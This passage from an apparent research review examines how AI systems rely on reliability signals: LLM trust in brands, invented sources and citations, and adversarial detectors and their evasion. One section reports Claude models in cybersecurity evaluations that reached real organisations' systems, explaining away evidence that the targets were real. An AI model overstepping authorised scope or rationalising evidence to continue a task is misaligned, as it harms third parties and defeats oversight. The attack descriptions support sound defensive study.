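|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

Pradhan and Goley conclude that the prompts produced blanket scepticism, but the checklist results look somewhat better than that. With the checklist, the gap between valid and impossible statistics widened on every model, and GPT-5.4's trust in impossible statistics fell much more than its trust in valid ones. On Qwen and OLMo, however, the checklist increased the pull of impossible statistics as well as valid ones.

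### News brands and source names

A well-known publisher's name is another sign of credibility. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, studied how it affects vision-language models, which read images as well as text. They made screenshots of news articles, changed only the publisher's name at the top, and asked each model whether this was a credible, trustworthy news source.

Given the same articles, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that anyone can download, showed a preference for "yes" over "no" equivalent to a probability of about 99.8% for *The New York Times* and about 1% for the *National Enquirer*. Showing the logo without the name produced a similar ranking. The ranking agreed well with ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets, so the brand is useful evidence when the screenshot is genuine.

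The researchers then wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One cited named people and public records. The other used anonymous sources and sensational language.

| Publisher | Well-sourced article | Poorly sourced article |
|---|---|---|
| High-credibility brand | 99% | 83% |
| Low-credibility brand | 27% | 1% |

These percentages are also converted from the model's average preference for "yes". A poorly sourced article with a trusted brand was much more convincing than a well-sourced article with a distrusted one. Overall, the brand had about 1.8 times as much effect as the quality of the sourcing. The brand had more effect than the sourcing in five of the seven models tested, and a web address alone had more effect in four. In all seven models, the author's name and references to authorities within the article had much less effect than the sourcing.

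This exaggerates the problem a little, because the question was about the news source, and a publisher's reputation is relevant to that. The model might weigh brand and evidence differently if a user asked whether the article's claims were true. When Liao and Cao asked whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures, the model's answer depended on the article and hardly at all on the brand, so it could read the evidence. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the brand's effect by 89% on the one model they report. The warnings worked less well against impossible statistics, perhaps because ignoring a name is easier than checking a calculation.

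Anyone can put a publisher's logo on a picture. The model sees only the pixels, so it can't confirm that the publisher produced the article. An attacker could use a trusted logo to make a weak story look credible, or a distrusted one to make people dismiss a sound story.

A source doesn't need an established reputation for a language model to trust it. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models using invented sources. The researchers gave each model two tables about invented people or organisations that disagreed about a single fact, such as a person's nationality, and measured how the answer changed when they attributed each table to a source. Eleven models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to prefer newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers.

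The prompt was the models' only source of information about these sources. A name that sounded like a government registry was enough to make a claim more convincing, and an attacker can invent such a name as easily as the researchers did. Even when the models could respond that the question had no answer, most usually chose one of the two conflicting facts.

Models could reverse these preferences and favour the less credible source's claim if it appeared more than once. Repeated claims may look like independent confirmation, but one person can post the same claim many times, just as one transmitter can send a full set of false satellite signals. Schuster and colleagues used additional training to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79.2%, while keeping at least 72.5% of the models' original source preferences. However, those preferences still depend on names that an attacker can copy.

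### Citations as signs of reliability

When a language model searches the web, it usually adds links to its answer. The reader, or a program that uses the answer, may take a working link as a sign that the answer is well supported. But the linked page may not support the claim, or may not be a good source.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites to ten search-equipped models from five companies. They compared 761,495 citations with the text of the linked pages. A language model classified the citations, and its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators on samples.

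They found that 30.6% of the citations misrepresented the page, usually because the claim did not appear there. In 27.1% of the citations, the type of source did not suit the subject. A personal blog, for example, might be acceptable for a cooking question but not for a medical one. In 5.1%, the page's purpose did not suit the question, since a page that aims to sell a product may be a poor source of neutral facts. The published breakdown implies that about 53% of the citations had at least one of these three problems.

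A model can cite suitable types of sources and still misrepresent what they say. GPT-5 cited an unsuitable type of source only 8.0% of the time, but 42.3% of its citations misrepresented the page. The Claude Haiku model cited unsuitable sources more often, 30.1% of the time, but only 12.3% of its citations misrepresented the page. A program that accepted GPT-5's answers because they linked to official websites would accept many claims that those websites do not support.

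Differences between companies, rather than between individual models, accounted for 88% to 96% of the variation in citation quality. Seo and colleagues think the companies' search systems are the main reason. They also describe their failure rates as lower bounds, because they could not retrieve many forum pages, which are more likely to be unsuitable. That argument is stronger for suitability than for accuracy, because an accurate citation could look unsupported if the program retrieved only part of the page.

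This imitation can happen without anyone intending it, because the model produces a claim and a link together, and the link makes the claim look as if it has been checked. Someone who wants to promote a product can also exploit this by publishing pages that the search system is likely to find.

### A simulation that was real

The signs described so far made a source look better than it was. In 2026, several Claude models instead relied on a false statement from a legitimate source. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's tests of its models' hacking abilities, in which the models had to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional organisation's network. According to their instructions, everything was a simulation and they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company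 that ran the test environments, the models did have internet access, and they reached systems belonging to three real organisations.

This is accidental imitation, because Anthropic had not intended to deceive the models. The statement in the prompt was supposed to indicate that the test environment was sealed off. The prompt would have passed a check on who wrote it. The realism of the targets also gave little warning, because designers of such tests commonly include realistic details, so a convincing company website might be part of a simulation or on the real internet.

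The three models treated contrary evidence differently.

| Model | Contrary evidence | How the model interpreted it | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real | In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It noticed that its plan would be a real attack if the internet was real | It decided that the internet was simulated | No |
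| Internal research model | The system belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise | It concluded that the system was real | Yes |

Mythos 5 gave two reasons for concluding that it was in a simulation. It did not recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates for its connections, although the certificates were genuine, and it took the date, 2026, to show that someone had staged the environment. But a model's training data ends before people start using it, so a model in real use will encounter dates and organisations that were not in that data. Mythos 5 never reconsidered, and it interpreted later signs of real activity as part of the test.

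The research model initially made the same assumption, and Anthropic acknowledges that it went further before stopping than the company would have wanted. It was the newest of the three models, but the company warns against inferring a trend. The models had different tasks and evidence, and only six of the review's 141,006 runs were involved. A proper comparison would require giving each model the same sequence of clues and recording when it dropped the assumption.

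In its first report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment*, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers want. Anthropic's later *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, still lists operational security as a cause but adds two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions.

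A further review found a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers all four and names biased reasoning as one of two recurring problems. Security Affairs' *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes this as interpreting evidence selectively to favour whatever conclusion lets the model continue its task. In one example, an older model identified the company it had found as real but assumed it had permission because the system was reachable from the test network. It stopped only when researchers told it clearly that it had no authorization.

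The early version of Opus 4.6 considered that it might have reached a stranger's system in only 1% of its reasoning blocks, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. When Anthropic questioned the model afterwards, it described the system as a target built for the exercise 79% of the time, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise 21% of the time. Anthropic was less concerned about this incident than the others, partly because the model had tried eight times to end the task before it took any harmful action.

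Biased reasoning makes the false statement harder to correct, because more evidence won't help if the model interprets each new fact as part of the simulation. A model that took the statement only as a starting assumption could give it up when the evidence pointed the other way. We also can't tell from these cases how much of the behaviour came from trusting the prompt and how much from wanting to finish the task, because both pushed the models towards the same conclusion. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is investigating the incidents. Its agreement to do so initially runs for eight weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, published in September.

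An attacker could deliberately tell an agent the same falsehood, that a real system is part of an authorised test. Anthropic thinks its models probably would not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had listed which systems were in scope. A list would have been more specific than the word "simulation", but the models would still have had to interpret it correctly. A network block enforced outside the model would have kept the models offline whatever they believed.

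## Can a second check detect the imitation?

An altered picture reaches a classifier by the same route as an ordinary one, so there is no equivalent of a network block. Engineers have therefore tried adding a detector for manipulated inputs as a second check. If the detector raises an alarm, the picture goes to the fallback; otherwise, the trust rule uses the classifier's confidence as before.

Detecting an altered picture seems easier than classifying it, because the detector only has to work out whether someone has altered the picture, not what it originally showed. Researchers have looked for traces of the alteration, such as unusual pixel patterns or a classification that changes when they blur the picture slightly.

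But the detector is itself an indicator. It computes a score from the picture, and a normal score is taken as a sign that nobody has tampered with the input, which the detector can't observe. An attacker who knows how the score is computed can search for an input that produces both a wrong answer and a normal score, as in the attack on TriScore.

### Ten detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tests ten detectors that other researchers had proposed over the previous year. It considers three kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the detector. An attacker with no knowledge of the detector attacks only the classifier. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the detector's type and training method, but has to train a substitute on other data.

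One detector added an eleventh class, "manipulated", to a network for handwritten digits. The engineers trained the network on ordinary digits and on altered ones given this label. The detector caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker knew everything about it, the attack succeeded on every digit, and the average change was only 10% larger than for a network without the detector. When the attacker had limited knowledge and no access to the trained network, the attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as without the detector, so keeping the network secret gave almost no protection.

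The table shows the average size of the change an attacker with full knowledge needed for four of the detectors. As in the attack on unrecognisable pictures, size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

| What the detector uses | Pictures | Change without detector | Change with detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extra class for manipulated pictures | Digits | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
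| A separate network trained on altered pictures | Digits | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| A network attached to the classifier's internal layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Closeness to training pictures of the same class | Digits | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

The last detector had a real effect on digits, because it forced a change of 3.81, which people can start to notice. It did not work on CIFAR-10, where about 80% of altered pictures looked more typical of their new class than the originals did of theirs. None of the ten detectors forced visible changes to CIFAR-10 pictures.

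Another detector worked on MNIST digits only because of how the collection was prepared. The digits' border pixels are almost always exactly zero, and the detector picked up the slightly positive values that ordinary attacks leave there. Carlini and Wagner got past it by changing digits only in the ways that ordinary digits vary. On CIFAR-10, where pictures have no blank border, they found no detectable difference between altered and ordinary pictures.

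Some of the original tests had also used weak attacks. The detector attached to the internal layers caught 99% of pictures from two simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and rejected 28% of ordinary pictures. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker with no knowledge of them.

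A detector can also look safer than it is because the attack used to test it is poorly designed. One detector ran the network repeatedly with some of its units randomly switched off and flagged a picture if the answers varied too much. It caught 95% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures when the attacker didn't know about it, and it still caught 60% when the researchers first designed an attack against it. They traced the problem to their own objective, in which the detector's score varied so widely in size that no single weight could balance it against the other aims. With a different objective, they defeated this detector too.

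*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) reports that later tests broke many newer detectors as well. In 2025, researchers tested defences for language models with attacks designed for each defence, and most of the defences also failed.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr gives a more general reason for doubt than these failures, which might just mean that nobody has found the right detector yet. He proved that anyone with a detector that resists changes up to a distance ε could use it to build a classifier that resists changes up to ε/2. A very good detector would therefore also solve much of the classification problem it was supposed to avoid.

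Here a detector is a classifier that can also reject a picture, which the formula writes as ⊥. Let *x* be an ordinary picture, *y* its true class and *f* the detector. The detector is robust on *x* at distance ε if

$$f(x) = y \quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat{x}) \in \{y, \bot\} \text{ for every } \hat{x} \text{ with } d(x,\hat{x}) \le \varepsilon$$

The classifier has to classify the unaltered picture correctly, so it can't succeed by rejecting everything. It may reject altered pictures, but it must never accept one and assign it the wrong class. The distance *d* can be any metric, meaning a measure of distance with the usual geometric properties.

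Suppose an attacker changes *x* into *x̂*, and the distance between them is at most ε/2. The new classifier works like this:

1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If it accepts the picture, return the class it gives.
2. If it rejects the picture, search all the pictures within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and return the class of that picture.

The search always finds something, because the original picture *x* is within ε/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts *x*. Whatever the search finds is also within ε/2 of *x̂*, so it is within ε of *x*. The detector never accepts a wrong class in that range, so whatever the search finds has the right class.

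For example, put the original picture at 0 on a line, and let ε be 4. If an attacker moves the picture to 2 and the detector rejects it, the classifier searches from 0 to 4 for a picture the detector accepts. It will find at least the original, and every accepted picture in that range has the right class. If the attacker had moved the picture to 3, the search would run from 1 to 5. It would miss the original and might find a picture at 5 with the wrong class, so the guarantee covers only half of ε.

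Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect one or two flipped bits, because the result is not a valid message. It can correct only one flipped bit, by choosing the nearest valid message.

The proof also works in reverse. An engineer can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that accepts a picture only if every other picture within ε/2 gets the same class. Suppose an attacker moves *x* by ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong class. The picture halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. It must get the wrong class because the detector accepted the altered picture, but it must get the right class because the classifier is robust around *x*, which is a contradiction. This detector can produce many false alarms, because it also rejects an unaltered picture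 if the classifier is not robust around it.

Neither construction is practical with an ordinary deep network. Even a small picture has thousands of values that can change, so searching every picture close to it would take far too long. Tramèr uses the result to check whether claims about detectors are plausible.

### What a strong claim implies

Suppose a paper reports that its CIFAR-10 detector is robust on 90% of pictures when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255. The proof turns that detector into a slow classifier that is robust on 90% of pictures at 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data was robust on about 79% at that limit. So either the paper contains a major unreported advance in classification, or its claim is wrong.

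The new classifier is allowed unlimited computing time, so one possible way out is that an enormous search could achieve what fast classifiers can't. Tramèr doubts this but does not rule it out. Adversarial training can already make a network resist attacks on all of its CIFAR-10 training pictures, yet the network does much worse on new pictures. This suggests that networks mainly lack training data, which the construction doesn't add.

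He applied the check to 14 published detectors. Many papers reported only error rates, so he estimated the share of robust pictures by subtracting all the error rates from 100%. One CIFAR-10 detector had 5% ordinary classification errors, 19% missed attacks and 20% false alarms, which leaves 56%. The estimate is cautious because the same picture can count as more than one error.

The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best one known. The table gives some examples. The limits in the first three rows apply to the total change, and those in the last two apply to the change in each pixel value.

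| Pictures | Attack limit | Share robust, according to the claim | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

The claim in the first row can't hold against every attack. A change of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could usually turn a 4 into a clear 9. The researchers designed an attack for this detector, but it was probably far from the strongest possible. Most of the other papers tested only fixed attacks that weren't adapted to the detector.

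The claim in the fourth row is one of the two that passed the check. Passing shows only that a claim does not imply a breakthrough, so the claim could still be wrong.

The proof also allows for a real gain, because a system that can reject pictures may withstand changes twice as large as one that cannot. This agrees with the results for *certified* defences, whose designers prove that no attack within the limit can succeed on a given share of pictures. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier was robust on 39% of pictures at a limit of 4/255, and a certified detector on 37% at 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. The reject option roughly doubled the change the system could withstand, but most pictures still had no guarantee.

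The result doesn't cover every kind of attack. It requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two pictures is never greater than the distance through a third. The usual measure for a sticker on an object, the area it covers, doesn't satisfy this condition. The result also assumes that every picture has a correct class. A picture of a house number has no correct class in an animal classifier, so the proof doesn't apply to attacks that make such unrelated pictures look familiar.

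### Whether an answer survives small changes

One of the most popular second checks is to change the input slightly and see whether the answer stays the same. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026), the check makes six altered copies of each picture: one rotated by two degrees, one slightly brighter, one with higher contrast, one with faint noise, one blurred, and one compressed as a JPEG. The score is the average of two numbers: the share of copies that keep the original answer, and one minus the average change in confidence.

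If five of the six copies keep the answer and the confidence changes by 0.1 on average, the score is (0.833 + 0.9)/2, or about 0.87.

On ordinary pictures, this check was worse than the classifier's confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. For one group of convolutional networks, its average AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Kalita and Singh explain this using the *margin*, the gap between the two highest raw class scores. A small change to the picture can switch the answer only if it moves the raw scores far enough to close the gap:

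$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

Here Δ is the list of changes in the class scores, and ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. Two classes with a margin of 3 can't change places unless ‖Δ‖ is at least 2.1. The confidence already reflects the margin, so the check can add information only if the scores change more for wrong answers than for right ones with the same margin. On ordinary pictures, ‖Δ‖ separated right from wrong answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515.

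An attack changes this, because it can give a wrong answer a large margin. Blurring or compressing the picture may undo part of the attacker's adjustment. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that their check would do better than confidence on attacked pictures. They tested it on 14 CIFAR-10 networks with a PGD attack that was not designed to evade the check. The table shows the AUROC for telling clean pictures from attacked ones.

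| Score | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Consistency under six changes | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Movement of the internal representation | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

As predicted, attacked pictures had higher confidence than clean ones in about 98% of pairs at the largest limit. An operator could in theory treat very high confidence as suspicious, but would then reject many of the classifier's best answers, and an attacker could stop raising the confidence once it looked ordinary. The check with the best score in the table used the same six changes but measured how far they moved the network's internal representation, instead of whether they changed its answer.

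Kalita and Singh then attacked their own check on four of the networks. The attacker again tried to cause a wrong answer, but now also to keep the answer stable under the six changes. The weight λ set how much stability mattered.

| Limit | λ | Attacks that changed the answer | AUROC for detecting attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
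| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

With a weight of 5, attacked pictures were usually more stable than clean ones, so the check could not flag them, but the attack rarely changed the answer. With a weight of 1, the attack still changed 70% or 86% of answers, and detection was much closer to guessing than before.

Among the attacked pictures, wrong answers were still less stable than right ones. The check separated the two with an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.87 at every weight, while confidence never did better than 0.50. Detecting wrong answers matters more to an operator than detecting tampering, because an attack that leaves the right answer in place does little harm.

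The results suggest that fooling the classifier conflicts with staying stable, much more than the two aims in the attack on TriScore conflict with each other. But the results come from one type of attack with 20 steps and only two weights above zero. A better objective might satisfy both aims, as one did for the detector that switched units off at random. The researchers say stronger attacks may break the trade-off, and they do not claim robustness.

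The check is also of limited use against accidental imitation. Random noise in a picture can make a network overconfident, and in those cases consistency separated right from wrong answers better than the margin did, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Combining consistency with confidence in one score improved results on noisy pictures by 0.13 when the researchers fitted the combination on labelled examples of the same noise, but by just 0.002 when they fitted it only on other kinds of damage, such as blur. An operator would therefore need to know what kind of damage to expect.

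In *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) describe a stability check that they hope to use in aviation. They make 1,000 randomly changed copies of a picture and accept the network's answer if enough of the copies get the same answer. They set the size of the changes and the threshold separately for each class. On one CIFAR-10 network, the method accepted 99% of genuine frogs and caught 99% of altered pictures that the network called frogs. For cats, it accepted only 51% of the genuine pictures and caught 91% of the altered ones.

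The method was calibrated on PGD attacks and tested on the same kind of attack, so the tests don't show what would happen if an attacker targeted the count. Katz and colleagues say the results as a whole do not meet aviation standards. For the most serious failures, regulators accept a probability of about one in a billion per hour of operation, and a few hundred altered frog images are far too few to demonstrate such a rate.

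### Smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* uses noisy copies to produce the answer itself. The system adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. If an attacker changes the picture by much less than the spread of the noise, most noisy copies of the original could also have come from the altered picture, so the share of copies in each class can't change much.

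This gives a guarantee. If a noisy copy gets the leading class with probability *p*, which must be above one half, no change smaller than *R* can alter the answer:

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The standard deviation of the noise is σ, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability *p*. In practice, the system estimates *p* from a sample and uses a cautious lower bound. The guarantee covers the answer's stability but not its correctness.

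With σ at 0.1 and *p* at 0.9, *R* is about 0.13. An attacker who can change all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 can make a total change of about 1.74, nearly 14 times as large. Covering that attack with the same *p* would take noise with a standard deviation of about 1.36, more than the full range from black to white. Hardly any picture would be recognisable under that much noise, so in practice *p* would be far below 0.9.

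ROSS, the noise-based OOD detector by Stoica and colleagues, smooths a familiarity score instead of an answer, by taking the median score of the 25 noisy copies. To shift the median, an attacker has to change the scores of about half the copies. The table shows how the amount of noise affected AUROC on CIFAR-10, with no attack and when an attacker tried to make unfamiliar pictures look familiar.

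| Noise (σ) | No attack | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

More noise made the detector worse on unaltered pictures but, up to a point, better against the strongest attack. At the noise level the researchers chose, 0.1, the detector was still useful against a small attack. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, it accepted 59% of the unfamiliar pictures attacked at 2/255, compared with 93% for the same score without smoothing. At 8/255, it accepted 88%, and its AUROC was 0.54, which is close to guessing but much better than the unsmoothed score's 0.04.

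Even these figures may be too high, because the attacks targeted the underlying score rather than ROSS as a whole. In a smaller test, Stoica and colleagues attacked ROSS itself, with slightly less success. They argue that the underlying score gives the attacker a more precise direction to follow, while averaging over random noise gives only a rough one. This may be true, but an attacker who knows the whole detector can still use the simpler attack. The search in the smaller test failed to find an attack as strong as that one, so the test gives little evidence about the best possible attack. Stoica and colleagues present ROSS's resistance as an experimental result, without a guarantee like the one for smoothed classifiers.

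ROSS took only about 1.2 times as long as the plain confidence score on a graphics processor that handled all 25 copies together.

Kalita and Singh offer a guarantee that is easier to obtain but covers a weaker kind of disturbance. They measure how far their six mild changes move the class scores on 1,000 unlabelled pictures, and use the results to set a threshold for the margin. In theory, at most 5% of new pictures can have a margin above the threshold and still change class under one of the six changes. In 84 test runs, the highest rate was 0.3%. About 23% of pictures passed the threshold, and the classifier was right on 98.9% of those, compared with 82.6% of the rest.

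This would be a useful filter for the wildlife camera as long as the new pictures came from the same population as the 1,000. It does not defend against an attacker, who can widen the margin of a wrong answer.

### When detection is worth adding

The case against detectors is strongest when an attacker can study the system or try many inputs and see which ones it accepts. Keeping the detector secret doesn't help much if the attacker can guess its type and train a similar one. In these cases, an operator should assume that a determined attacker will eventually get past the detector, unless a proof covers the attack.

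Many attackers won't make that effort. Someone who downloads a standard attack program may not know there is a detector, and someone with many possible targets may move on when the first attempt fails. A detector can work well against such attackers, but how well depends on the data. The detector with the extra class caught 98.5% of altered digits. A similar one needed a false-alarm rate of 40% to catch 70% of altered CIFAR-10 pictures, and TriScore caught even fewer on ImageNet, though with far fewer false alarms. An operator therefore needs to test the detector on realistic pictures with strong attacks, even if they don't expect anyone to target it.

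A detector can also make an attack harder, even for someone who knows about the detector, if evading it conflicts with the attacker's other aims. In tests on images of digits, one detector forced changes large enough for people to notice. Power and distortion checks create a similar conflict for someone spoofing a navigation receiver. But a larger change to an image hinders the attacker only if somebody would see it. If a program files pictures that nobody looks at, the attacker can make the change as large as necessary.

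## What can be proved about relying on an indicator?

Most of the evidence so far comes from tests of particular indicators, but a proof can cover every possible rule, as Tramèr's reduction does for detectors that resist small changes. Some proofs set limits that apply to every indicator, with or without an attacker. Others show that a rule is safe under certain assumptions.

### A minimum for the two kinds of error

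Suppose reliable cases produce observations with distribution *P* and unreliable cases with distribution *Q*. An observation is everything the rule can use, such as a confidence score, a whole picture or a set of satellite ranges. The *total variation distance*, TV(*P*, *Q*), is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to the same set of observations. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same observation.

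Let *A* be the set of observations that the rule accepts. The rule rejects a share 1 − *P*(*A*) of reliable cases and accepts a share *Q*(*A*) of unreliable ones, so

$$\text{false alarms} + \text{false accepts} = 1 - P(A) + Q(A) = 1 - \big(P(A) - Q(A)\big)$$

$$\ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

The second line follows because the difference for any set is at most TV. If TV is 0.3, the two rates add up to at least 70%. A rule that rejects only 5% of reliable cases must then accept at least 65% of unreliable ones.

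For example, suppose an indicator has three possible readings, with these probabilities:

| Reading | Reliable cases | Unreliable cases |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 30% |
| Medium | 30% | 30% |
| Low | 10% | 40% |

Here TV is 0.3. Accepting only high readings gives 40% false alarms and 30% false accepts, while accepting high and medium readings gives 10% and 60%. Each pair adds up to 70%, the lowest possible total. To bring false alarms down to 5%, the rule would also have to accept a random half of the low readings, which would raise false accepts to 80%. The 65% is therefore a lower bound, and the false accept rate for a particular indicator may be higher.

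Further processing of the same observation can't beat the bound, because a rule that uses the processed version is still a rule about the original observation. If *P* and *Q* describe whole pictures, the bound covers every score that could be computed from a picture. The RAIM residual is an extreme case. A consistent set of false ranges leaves the residual's distribution unchanged, so TV is zero and the two error rates add up to 100% at any threshold. Only a new measurement can help, such as a signal's direction of arrival, which is why extra antennas can detect false signals that the residual can't.

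Nobody knows the exact distributions of real pictures, so engineers can't calculate how good the best detector would be. But a detector's measured error rates put a lower limit on TV. The noise-based detector ROSS rejected 5% of familiar pictures and accepted 46% of unfamiliar ones, so TV between those two groups was at least 0.49. TV could be much higher, so one detector's poor result doesn't prove that the pictures are hard to tell apart.

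An attacker can choose *Q* and will try to make it as close to *P* as possible. The bound then depends on the smallest distance the attacker can achieve, which may be much smaller than the distance between familiar pictures and ordinary unfamiliar ones.

We can learn much more from several readings than from one. Suppose a hundred independent readings come either all from reliable cases or all from unreliable ones. With the probabilities in the table, the expected number of low readings is 10 if the cases are reliable and 40 if they are unreliable. A rule that rejects the batch at 22 or more low readings would be wrong less than once in a thousand in either case. However, it would almost never reject a batch of 99 good pictures and one bad one.

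### Learning from familiar examples alone

An engineer would need to know both *P* and *Q* to choose the best rule, but in practice has examples of familiar inputs and none of the unfamiliar inputs that will appear later. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs without such examples.

In their definition, the algorithm trains only on labelled familiar examples. It is then judged on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, by comparing its average error with that of the best rule in some class of rules. OOD detection is *learnable* if the gap between the two errors shrinks to zero as the number of training examples grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. The algorithm can therefore still make errors if the best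 rule in the class does.

Even this can be impossible. Suppose, as an extreme case, that familiar and unfamiliar pictures look exactly the same. The best rule accepts everything if 10% of pictures are unfamiliar and rejects everything if 90% are, and it is wrong 10% of the time in either situation. But the training data look the same in both situations, so the algorithm can't choose a different rule for each. Whatever share of pictures its rule rejects, the error rates in the two situations add up to 100%, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

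Fang and colleagues proved that overlap makes learning impossible if the algorithm has to handle every possible pair of distributions. The only exception is a class of rules that offers no choice about which inputs to call unfamiliar. They proved a similar result for AUROC, although AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If night pictures overlap with one group of familiar pictures and foggy pictures with another, the best ranking for detecting night pictures may be a poor one for detecting foggy pictures.

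Learning can also fail when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. In ordinary classification, algorithms can learn any class of rules with a finite *VC dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed design usually meet this condition. But Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm using such a class can learn OOD detection for every non-overlapping pair of distributions, because the class isn't flexible enough to separate them all. The result assumes that, for each input, at least one rule in the class flags it, and that at least one rule accepts infinitely many inputs.

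For fully connected networks, they found that learning is possible in this setting exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital pictures satisfy that condition. But a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. An algorithm that must handle every pair of distributions on so many inputs could need an impossibly large number of training examples.

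In a more realistic case, an engineer works with a few fixed training collections. If there are finitely many possible familiar distributions and the inputs stay within a bounded range, learning is possible exactly when the rules meet a compatibility condition. For each familiar distribution, a single rule must come as close as desired to the best result on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar population that might accompany them. The condition specifies what the engineer must assume about the unfamiliar inputs, but the training collection can't confirm the assumption. Fang and colleagues conclude that people shouldn't expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere. This fits earlier tests, in which detector rankings changed between collections.

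### Assumptions that make learning possible

Fang and colleagues require one rate of learning that applies to every distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call this *uniform* learnability, which means the engineer can say in advance how many examples will be enough for a given accuracy. In *non-uniform* learnability, the algorithm determines as it runs when it has enough examples. It must stop eventually, but may need many more examples for some distributions than for others.

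The weaker requirement still doesn't make learning possible for all non-overlapping distributions. Suppose familiar inputs can fall anywhere on a line segment. An algorithm sees a few thousand of them, stops and accepts the whole segment. But almost the same sample could have come from a huge number of isolated points spread along the segment, with unfamiliar inputs at other points in between. In that case, the algorithm would accept the unfamiliar inputs too. If it waited until it had seen each point twice, it would never stop on the continuous segment, where points don't repeat.

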